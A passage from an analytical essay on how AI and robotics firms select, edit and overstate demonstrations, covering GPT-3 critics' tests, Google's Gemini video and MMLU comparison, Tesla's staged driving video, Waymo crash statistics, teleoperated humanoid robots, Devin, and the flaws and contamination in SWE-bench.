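Critics can also choose which samples to show. In August 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in *MIT Technology Review*, with the subtitle "OpenAI's language generator has no idea what it's talking about". OpenAI had given journalists access but put off Marcus and Davis's requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. One prompt described a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

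The article linked to *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, where Marcus and Davis listed all 157 tests they had run and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They disclosed that they had written the prompts to be difficult, first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably. They kept no record of the dropped prompts. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and warned others not to use the list as a benchmark.

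This was better disclosure than most companies offer, but it did not include the total number of prompts tried. Marcus and Davis had kept prompts because a closely related system failed on them, so GPT-3 would presumably have done better on the prompts as first written than its 45% on the list. That 45% is still informative, because it shows that GPT-3 could succeed on many prompts that the related system had failed.

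Most of the prompts were run twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7, and the results often differed. One prompt described a child born while the mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo at 0.7. Printing either answer alone would have been misleading. The critics also graded the answers themselves, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they failed an answer in which a diner without a spoon asks a neighbour to share one.

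### Replies with other prompts

Some of GPT-3's defenders argued that a bad answer may reflect a bad prompt. A model trained to continue web text won't necessarily follow a silly question with a sensible answer. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* retried examples that Marcus had used, apparently earlier ones against GPT-2. Its author put the questions inside a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering even silly questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well. The author recalled rerunning GPT-3 once, because it had frozen.

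This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-3 could not answer such questions at all. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 was reliable, because the person choosing the prompt already knew the answers. Someone who rewrites a prompt until the right answer appears is selecting the best of n prompts, which a user who doesn't know the answer cannot do.

Both camps kept selecting examples, and often admitted it. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used six of the prompts to argue that AI was on a path to human-level ability. Davis and Marcus pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that the original list had about 80 distinct examples. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis described another set of his own as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story. Under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply to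 a different critic, a commenter posted riddles that GPT-3 had solved and called them "very cherry picked".

One genuine counterexample can refute a claim that a system always or never gets something right. But the subtitle of Marcus and Davis's article went well beyond what a list with 71 successes could support, just as "smart stuff" went beyond what the best of 25 essays could support.

### Launches in 2025 and 2026

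OpenAI's 2019 captions gave the number of samples tried, but leading laboratories do not appear to have made this a routine part of their launches. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a short story about AI and grief by an unreleased model that he said was good at creative writing. He gave the prompt but not the number of attempts. Coleman's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* collects reactions to the story, including a Gizmodo writer's verdict that the model's writing "still sucks". With only one story to judge, neither admirers nor critics could tell whether it was typical.

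Developers have been more careful with test scores. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model solved 72.5% of the problems on a software-engineering test, and 79.4% when the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring model picked one. Anthropic described the selection step by step in a note, but said only that the model made "multiple" attempts.

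## Google's Gemini video and other edited product launches

Companies can select which outputs to show, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, and in a launch video they can also edit the timing, the questions and how a person seems to use the product. On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of models that handle text, images, audio and video, with a film called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws, gestures and plays games at a table, and Gemini comments aloud, apparently while watching. The film had a million views within about a day, by which time a Bloomberg columnist had reported that no such conversation took place.

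### How Google made the video

A Google spokesperson told Olson, a columnist, that the company had made the demo by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Olson added in *Google's Gemini looks remarkable but it's still behind OpenAI* that Google did not specify in the video which Gemini model it was showing. It was probably Ultra, the largest, which the public could not yet use.

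| | What viewers saw | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Live video | Gave Gemini still frames |
| Questions | Short spoken ones | Typed prompts, some of them longer |
| Speed | Almost instant replies | Cut the delays |
| Length | Brief replies | Shortened Gemini's text |
| Preparation | None | Typed rules and worked examples for some games |

In one scene of the Gemini video, a hand silently makes three gestures, and Gemini quickly identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. Chen (2023) published the prompts for this scene in *How it's Made*, a post on Google's developer blog. When shown the gestures one at a time, Gemini described the open hand as an open hand, took the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door, and read the two extended fingers as the number two. It named the game when Google put all three pictures into one prompt and typed, "What do you think I'm doing?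 Hint: it's a game."

TechCrunch concluded that the model had to see all three gestures at once, but a person who saw only a fist might not think of the game either. The hint is a bigger problem because it ruled out most other answers, and the post includes no attempt without it. Google had also chosen three clear frames, so Gemini didn't have to find the gestures in video.

The cup game took even more preparation. In the video, Gemini seems to follow a ball of paper under moving cups. In the post, Google numbered the positions, typed out two example swaps with the ball's position after each, and asked Gemini to continue. Gemini got the third swap right. Chen wrote that it would not always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes misled it, but gave no success rate. The post also says "We have gotten Gemini to solve it" about a puzzle with a secret message, again without giving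 the number of attempts.

Google disclosed some of the editing, according to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye. A line at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout". The YouTube description mentioned the reduced delay and shortened outputs, but only below the "more" button, beside a link to the blog post. Neither notice mentioned the largest differences, the use of still frames and typed questions, so viewers had to follow the link to learn about them.

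### Google's defence

Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at Google DeepMind, replied on 7 December that all the prompts and outputs were real and that Google had shortened them. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* quotes him as adding that the video showed what experiences built with Gemini "could look like". *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reports that four days later another vice president, Sissie Hsiao, called the video "completely real".

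The defence holds for the outputs but is weaker for the prompts. TechCrunch, which called the video fake in its headline, accepted that Gemini appeared to have produced the replies. In the video, someone asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order, but the prompt in the blog post also included instructions to consider the distance from the Sun and explain the reasoning. Vinyals then published a version in which a short question worked, but only after an earlier instruction describing Gemini as an expert on planets.

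The larger problem was that the video misrepresented how people could use the product. Viewers would expect a video with "Hands-on" in its title to record something that happened, but "could look like" describes a forecast. Google opened live video input to developers a year later, in December 2024, with Gemini 2.0, and began offering it to paying users of its phone app in March 2025. The forecast was reasonable, but the video still overclaimed what the product could do in 2023.

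The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, asked whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how fast. In September 2024, nine months after the launch, Google agreed to show the film only alongside the blog post. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) says that NAD did not rule on the merits.

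### Two methods in one benchmark comparison

Google also advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The exam's creators had estimated expert human performance at 89.8%, so Google called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts.

The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 saw five solved examples and answered each question once. Gemini answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google used the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the answer Gemini gave without written reasoning. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report from the launch, gives both models' scores under each method.

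| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini therefore led by 2.7 points with one method and trailed by 2.7 with the other. In a third comparison, which used a single answer without written reasoning, the models were almost level at 84.0% and 84.2%. Gemini beat the human figure only with the method that the team introduced in this report. Without the fallback, the 32 reasoned answers gave it only 85.0%.

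The method was legitimate. Google set the agreement threshold on separate validation questions for both models, and a product could work the same way if someone paid for 32 answers to each question. Google also disclosed that the prompting techniques differed, in an asterisked note on its Gemini page, which by early 2024 showed the 90.0% beside the 86.4%. The same page listed a clear loss to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But a reader who remembered only the 90.0% and the 86.4% would have believed in a 3.6-point lead that neither method produced when applied to both models.

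### Duplex: recorded calls, then live ones

Google had faced similar doubts in May 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that telephones businesses for its user. It booked a haircut in one call and tried to reserve a restaurant table in the other. Axios pointed out that the staff did not give their business's name or ask for the customer's phone number, and that the recordings had no background noise. Google would not identify the businesses or say whether it had edited the calls.

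In late June Google let reporters answer Duplex's calls at restaurants in New York and California. The reporters could improvise, so Google no longer controlled both sides of the conversation, although it still chose the setting and the task. Google said Duplex completed about four in five calls without human help.

Google told the *New York Times* in May 2019 that about 25% of the public service's calls began with a human caller, and that a person stepped in on about 15% of the rest. About 64% (0.75 × 0.85) were therefore automated from start to finish. The press trials had shown that Duplex could hold such a conversation, but they did not show customers how often a person would be making the call. Olson later recalled Duplex as technology that "didn't go anywhere", which is too harsh because the service did make reservations.

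### Apple's more capable Siri

On 10 June 2024 Apple presented a prerecorded video of a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on the user's personal information and interpret what was on the screen. Apple promoted these features again when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, but in March 2025 it postponed them indefinitely. In February 2026 it was still working on them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

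How much of this worked in June 2024 is disputed. Kessler Topaz, a law firm suing Apple on behalf of investors, alleges on its page *Apple, Inc* that the company "barely possessed a working prototype" and showed video mock-ups. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that the company had filmed real software, which then proved too unreliable to release. Viewers could not have told from the film alone which account was true.

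The National Advertising Division (NAD), a voluntary body, reviewed Apple's advertising in April 2025. It objected to an "Available Now" banner above features that Apple released over the following months or, in Siri's case, had not released at all. It also found that footnotes did not correct the impression that the features were already available. Apple withdrew the demonstration video. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that lawyers for Apple's customers then quoted NAD's findings in their lawsuit.

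The first of those customers, Peter Landsheft, sued in March 2025. Apple responded that it had said from the start the features would arrive over time, and that it had already delivered nearly two dozen. It agreed to pay $250 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid* lists the final hearing for September 2027, more than three years after the presentation.

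Apple's $250 million settlement covers about 37 million devices, and the lawyers may ask for up to $70 million of it, according to Berg (2026), in *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. Buyers can expect $25 per device, or up to $95 if few of them claim. If the lawyers receive the full $70 million, the remaining $180 million would pay $25 on only about one device in five. The customers' experts estimated from a survey that the Siri advertising added 5.5% to the price people paid, or about $2.26 billion in all. The settlement is 11% of that estimate, which no court tested.

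No court ruled on Apple's argument that a customer suffers no loss once a free update delivers the feature. If judges accept it, companies will have less reason to wait until a feature works before advertising it. The investors' separate suit continues. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that nobody had shown the company knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer.

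### What the law reaches

American law has no general rule against misleading demonstrations of AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that matter to customers, and it expects sellers to have evidence for factual claims before making them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act when a company misleads investors, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the deception was deliberate. States have their own consumer laws, and California's motor vehicle regulator used that state's against Tesla's marketing. These laws usually don't cover a laboratory that publishes its best output without saying anything false to buyers or investors.

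| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "World's first robot lawyer", as good as a human one | No lawyers had tested its quality | $193,000 and notices to subscribers (2025) |
| Presto Automation | Its AI took drive-through orders without people | People helped with the vast majority of orders, and early units used another firm's technology | SEC order to stop, no fine (2025) |
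| Nate | AI completed purchases in its shopping app | Workers in the Philippines did so, and automation was "effectively zero" | Founder charged with fraud (2025) |
| Workado | Detected AI-written text with over 98% accuracy | 53% in testing | Must have reliable evidence for accuracy claims (2025) |
| Growth Cave | Software automated "nearly 100%" of running an online course | Users did most of the work by hand | Judgment of nearly $50 million (January 2026) |
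| Air AI | Its product could replace customer-service staff | It misled small businesses about this and about earnings | $18 million judgment and a marketing ban (March 2026) |

The quotation about Nate comes from the indictment, as reported in Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts, according to the Department of Justice. The Workado case is closest to the problem of generality. Its detector was trained mainly on academic writing, and its accuracy was 53% on more general text, where guessing at random would be right about half the time.

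Authorities can also act against selective test results and misleading videos. The FTC objected that Evolv Technologies, which sells security scanners, had helped design a supposedly independent test report and removed negative findings from it, according to Loeb & Loeb. The 2024 settlement let Evolv's clients cancel their contracts. The truck maker Nikola paid a $125 million penalty in a case that included a video of a prototype truck apparently driving along a road when it was actually rolling downhill, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*.

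Two cases from August 2026 show how broad the label "AI enforcement" has become. Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", an AI marketing service that the FTC (2026) said they had falsely claimed to offer. The start-up GenesisAI settled with the SEC after raising more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. But the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes misstatements about revenue, valuation and customers, which any company could have made.

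### Prevention or punishment

Enforcement has mostly come after the damage. Journalists exposed Nate in June 2022, and the company had dissolved by January 2023 (Nisli, 2026). Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025, after investors had lost tens of millions of dollars. NAD acted on the Gemini film nine months after Olson explained how Google made it, and on Siri only after Apple announced the delay.

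Orders restrain the companies that receive them. Workado cannot simply repeat its 98% accuracy claim, and Air AI's operators may not market business opportunities again. It is much harder to establish whether the orders deter other companies. The steady arrival of new cases doesn't prove that deterrence has failed, because the agencies are looking harder and there are more AI products. Some of the conduct also predates the SEC's first penalties for false AI claims, which totaled just $400,000 for two investment firms in March 2024.

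In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of enabling fake reviews, because the original complaint did not meet the agency's standards. But the agency kept bringing cases over specific claims, and Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly.

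The best evidence of a wider effect is indirect. The law firm Loeb & Loeb now tells clients that "demo videos are claims" and that lawyers should review curated prompts, cherry-picked outputs and edited response times before release. Law firms profit from such reviews, and the advice does not show how many companies follow it. But a legal department can ask for the original prompts and failed takes before a launch, while Olson could question Google only after the video was public.

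## Tesla's 2016 driving video and demonstrations of robots

Tesla did not publish an account of how it made the self-driving video it released in October 2016, whereas Google linked to one under its Gemini film. The public could not read an engineer's sworn description of the Tesla filming until more than six years after the video's release.

### The filming of the video

The four-minute video shows a Tesla Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Its opening text says that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dictated that text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023). He wrote on Twitter that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

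Ashok Elluswamy worked on the video as an engineer and later became director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In mid-2022 he testified in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla had crashed in 2018 with Autopilot on. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* made the testimony public in January 2023. Elluswamy said Tesla had chosen the route beforehand and mapped it in 3D, and that drivers had taken control during test runs. An empty test car also hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention.

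*The New York Times* had reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, but from anonymous sources. An earlier clue to the number of failures was in Tesla's report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for 2016. It listed 182 disengagements, when the driver takes over or the software hands back control, in about 550 miles of autonomous driving that autumn. If disengagements had occurred at random, about one ten-mile drive in 27 would have had none. The odds on the filmed route may have been different, since Tesla had prepared for it, but anyone who found the report could have guessed that a drive without any was unusual.

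The test car apparently did make the trip in the final take, using software that customers did not have, and nothing in the testimony suggests that someone was secretly steering. Lawyers asked Elluswamy whether the video showed the performance of Autopilot in a production car at the time, and he answered, "It does not." He said the intent was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", much as Google's Oriol Vinyals defended the Gemini film. But the Tesla video's opening text was in the present tense and did not mention the map or the earlier takes.

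### California's case over Tesla's marketing

The DMV's case concerned the names and descriptions Tesla used on its website from May 2021, not the 2016 video. These included "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words and still could not.

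Tesla replied that it repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers also argued that "capabilities" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The judge let the case proceed. On Tesla's reading, the feature's name described what the cars would do later, but the company was already selling the feature under that name.

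After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both names broke state law and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the agency accepted the findings that December but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences.

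Tesla still wants to overturn the ruling. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that they did not make the car autonomous. It added that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). However, Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, an article highly critical of the company, reports that a poll Tesla presented found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

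Customers have had more trouble than the state in challenging Tesla's self-driving claims. The federal appeals court for the western states broke up a class action because the buyers could not prove that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Under this decision, customers may each have to show what they read, while a regulator can act against a phrase wherever it appears. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

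### Waymo's crash rates

In 2014, a ride in a self-driving car persuaded Andrej Karpathy that self-driving had arrived. Like the final take of Tesla's video, it was a single drive without intervention. The company behind the ride, now called Waymo, runs a driverless taxi service and publishes its crashes and the miles driven. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

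| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government. Waymo counts its own crashes from those reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It was 96% for crashes at intersections and 48% for rear-end crashes.

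Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, very close to Waymo's result. For all crashes that a person would probably report to the police, the reduction was 68%, although in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge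 which minor collisions a person would have reported. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, so not all of their data was independent.

These rates compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they do not show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. None of the areas has much snow, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Tesla's video also relied on a mapped route, but Waymo offers rides only in places it has prepared for, so mapping is part of its service.

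Fatal crashes are too rare to compare precisely yet, since American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. The results also cannot be extended to other companies' cars. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it.

### What a robot video leaves out

Driverless taxis operate among strangers every day, but the public sees most robots only in videos filmed by their makers. The maker can pick the best take, arrange the objects and speed up the footage. Viewers may also assume that a robot shaped like a person has a person's other abilities.

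In October 2019 OpenAI announced a humanlike robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained the hand's control program entirely in simulation, varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube so that it would cope with a real one. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) gives the success rate in its text but not in its title. In ten trials on a very difficult scramble, the best version of the program completed at least half of the required steps in six trials, and every step in two of those six.

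At that rate, OpenAI would need five attempts on average to film one full solution. With only ten trials, two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Gary Marcus, later a critic of GPT-3, objected to the word "solving" because a standard algorithm worked out the moves and the hand only carried them out. In the best trials, sensors inside the cube also tracked the positions of its faces. OpenAI disclosed both facts and was mainly claiming an advance in dexterity, which the trials support. Someone who saw only the title and a successful clip would probably have thought the hand was much more reliable than it was, and perhaps that it had worked out the moves itself.

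### Optimus and remote control

Teleoperation makes a robot look more general than it is, because a person decides how to handle each new request. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously.

On 10 October 2024, at a Tesla event at a film studio near Los Angeles, Optimus robots served drinks, chatted and played games with guests. Musk had told the audience that the robots would walk among them, without explaining how much people would control the robots. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots walked using AI but that Tesla's staff had remotely controlled some of their other actions. In a guest's video, the voice from one robot said that a human was assisting it. Guests could see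 that the robots' hands could hold a cup and that they could stand safely in a crowd. The conversations, perhaps the most impressive part, were poor evidence of what the robots could do alone.

A buyer also needs to know how fast a robot works and whether someone else has to operate it. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a home robot made by the company 1X. A person controlled it remotely for every task she saw, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A video of that task at ten times normal speed would last about half a minute and make the robot look more capable.

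Boston Dynamics, a robot maker owned by Hyundai, was more open when it showed its humanoid Atlas at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026. Atlas got up from the floor, walked around for several minutes and waved. The Associated Press reported that an engineer nearby was controlling it remotely, and that the company said Atlas would move on its own in real use. The live audience could see that Atlas got up and kept its balance without cuts or altered speed, but not whether it could choose its own actions or do factory work. Hyundai planned to start using it at its plant in Georgia in 2028.

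### Labels and blind trials

Some robotics groups now print "autonomous" and "1x speed" in the corner of their videos. If the labels are honest, viewers know that the robot was not under remote control and that the video's speed was not altered, but they don't know how many takes were filmed or how much the scene could vary. In January 2024, after Stanford University's wheeled robot Mobile ALOHA became famous for cooking a meal under remote control, Tony Zhao, one of the researchers behind it, posted a second video of its mistakes. Viewers still could not calculate how often those mistakes happened.

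Even researchers who count every trial can easily favour their own system by accident when a person resets the objects by hand and judges whether the robot succeeded. Toyota Research Institute (2025) addressed this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, which compared policies, the programs that turn a robot's camera images and other readings into movements. Some policies had first trained on many tasks, and others had learned only the task being tested.

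The institute tested the policies in random order, and the people running the robot did not know which one was in control. They matched the objects' starting positions by overlaying a reference picture on the camera image. The study covered about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Policies with broader training generally did better, and could learn new tasks with a fifth to a third as much data.

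The number of trials matters as much as the blinding. If a policy succeeds in five of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 19% to 81%. With 25 successes in 50 trials, the interval narrows to about 36% to 64%. The institute warned that many robotics papers use so few trials that their results may be noise. Its comparison is much better evidence than a video, but the institute chose the tasks and tested its own policies.

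*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gave those choices to outsiders. Evaluators at seven universities used the same model of robot arm but chose their own objects, rooms and instructions. For each task, they ran two policies without knowing which was which and recorded which did better. The researchers combined the results with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength. In its basic form, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

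exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are their strengths. The model can therefore rank policies that never met in a direct comparison. After more than 600 comparisons of seven policies, the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests on a fixed set of tasks at a single site.

As in NIST's speech recognition tests, developers could not prepare for the exact test or leave out failures. But the best of seven policies may still fail often, so a company that advertises first place should also publish how many tasks its robot completed. Both studies tested robot arms on fixed bases. Blind trials on humanoids would also have to account for walking and falls.

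## Devin and the testing of coding agents

A computer can check most software automatically, whereas a person has to reset the objects and judge the result each time a robot is tested. Developers of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little human help, therefore had a public benchmark early on. When the start-up Cognition launched an agent called Devin on 12 March 2024, it published a benchmark score and a set of videos. The score fairly represented what Devin could do, but the best-known video did not.

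### The freelance job

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, called Devin "a tireless, skilled teammate" and illustrated each of its abilities with one example. The post added that Cognition had given Devin real jobs on the freelancing website Upwork and that "it could do those too". The accompanying video was called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

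The client in the video wanted detailed instructions for using a server rented from Amazon to run an existing computer-vision model that detected road damage. Devin got the model to run on some pictures and compiled a report on the results. It did not write the instructions, and the video did not show anyone paying for the work.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, analyzed the video and did the job himself. It took him 36 minutes, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*. The timestamps in Devin's chat window spanned more than six hours and ran into the next day. Brown also noticed that Devin spent part of the video fixing errors in code it had just written, which viewers could easily have mistaken for errors in the client's code. One of its commands took the first five lines of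 a file and then the last five of those lines, so the second step had no effect.

Brown still thought the performance was "kind of impressive". Futurism's *Blame Devin* reports that he objected to the company's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work, which he called "just a lie". Cognition does not appear to have answered his points in detail. Most of the evidence against the video was visible on screen, but it took a programmer to notice it.

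### The benchmark score

Cognition tested Devin on SWE-bench, a benchmark that a Princeton-led team released in 2023. Each problem is based on a bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report or request and the project's code as it was before programmers resolved it, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to check its changes.

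The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passed and should still pass, to catch fixes that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Devin solved 13.86% of a random sample of roughly 570 of the benchmark's 2,294 problems. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that had been told which files to edit. Because the sample was random, Cognition had not picked the easy problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 17%. However, Cognition ran the test itself, on problems that anyone could look up.

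The same post supports its claim that Devin "can contribute to mature production repositories" with a single SWE-bench problem, a bug in how an algebra program handled logarithms. Readers could work out from the score later in the post, but not from the videos alone, that Devin failed about six in seven problems of this kind.

### Answer.AI's 20 tasks

Husain, Flath and Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI used Devin for a month on their own work and listed every task and its outcome in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

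| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin succeeded at the team's first two tasks. It copied data from one online service to another and, following instructions a user gave by phone, built a tool for checking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. It succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks. If the team had stopped after two, it would have published an enthusiastic review based on genuine experience.

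Three successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 38%, so the trial is compatible with the benchmark score but too small to measure Devin's ability precisely. Some of the tasks were also unusual. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on and that Devin could not learn from its documentation. One inconclusive task was impossible because the hosting service did not support what the team wanted. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that did not exist.

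Tasks that resembled the early successes also failed, and the team found this unpredictability worse than the failures themselves. Some reporters overstated the failure rate. Answer.AI recorded failures on 70% of the tasks, but TweakTown's headline gave 85% because it counted the three inconclusive tasks as failures.

Devin could be worth buying despite its unreliability. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), a customer compared it to three to five interns per engineer and considered it a good investment at $500 a month. The customer also wrote that such agents failed as soon as the work became slightly more complex.

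### How SWE-bench weakened

The original SWE-bench could make agents look worse than they were, because some tests rejected correct fixes and some problem descriptions left out what the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure. Leading laboratories soon quoted scores on it when launching models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

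Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one problem, the tests required a function named get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for things nobody had requested. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

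The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because they were hard for its model. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every fair problem and none of these would have scored about 84%, and the record had already reached 80.9%.

Contamination had the opposite effect, inflating scores. It affects many benchmarks, but SWE-bench was especially exposed because its problems and their solutions come from popular public projects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only that was not explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had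 risen in the previous six months.

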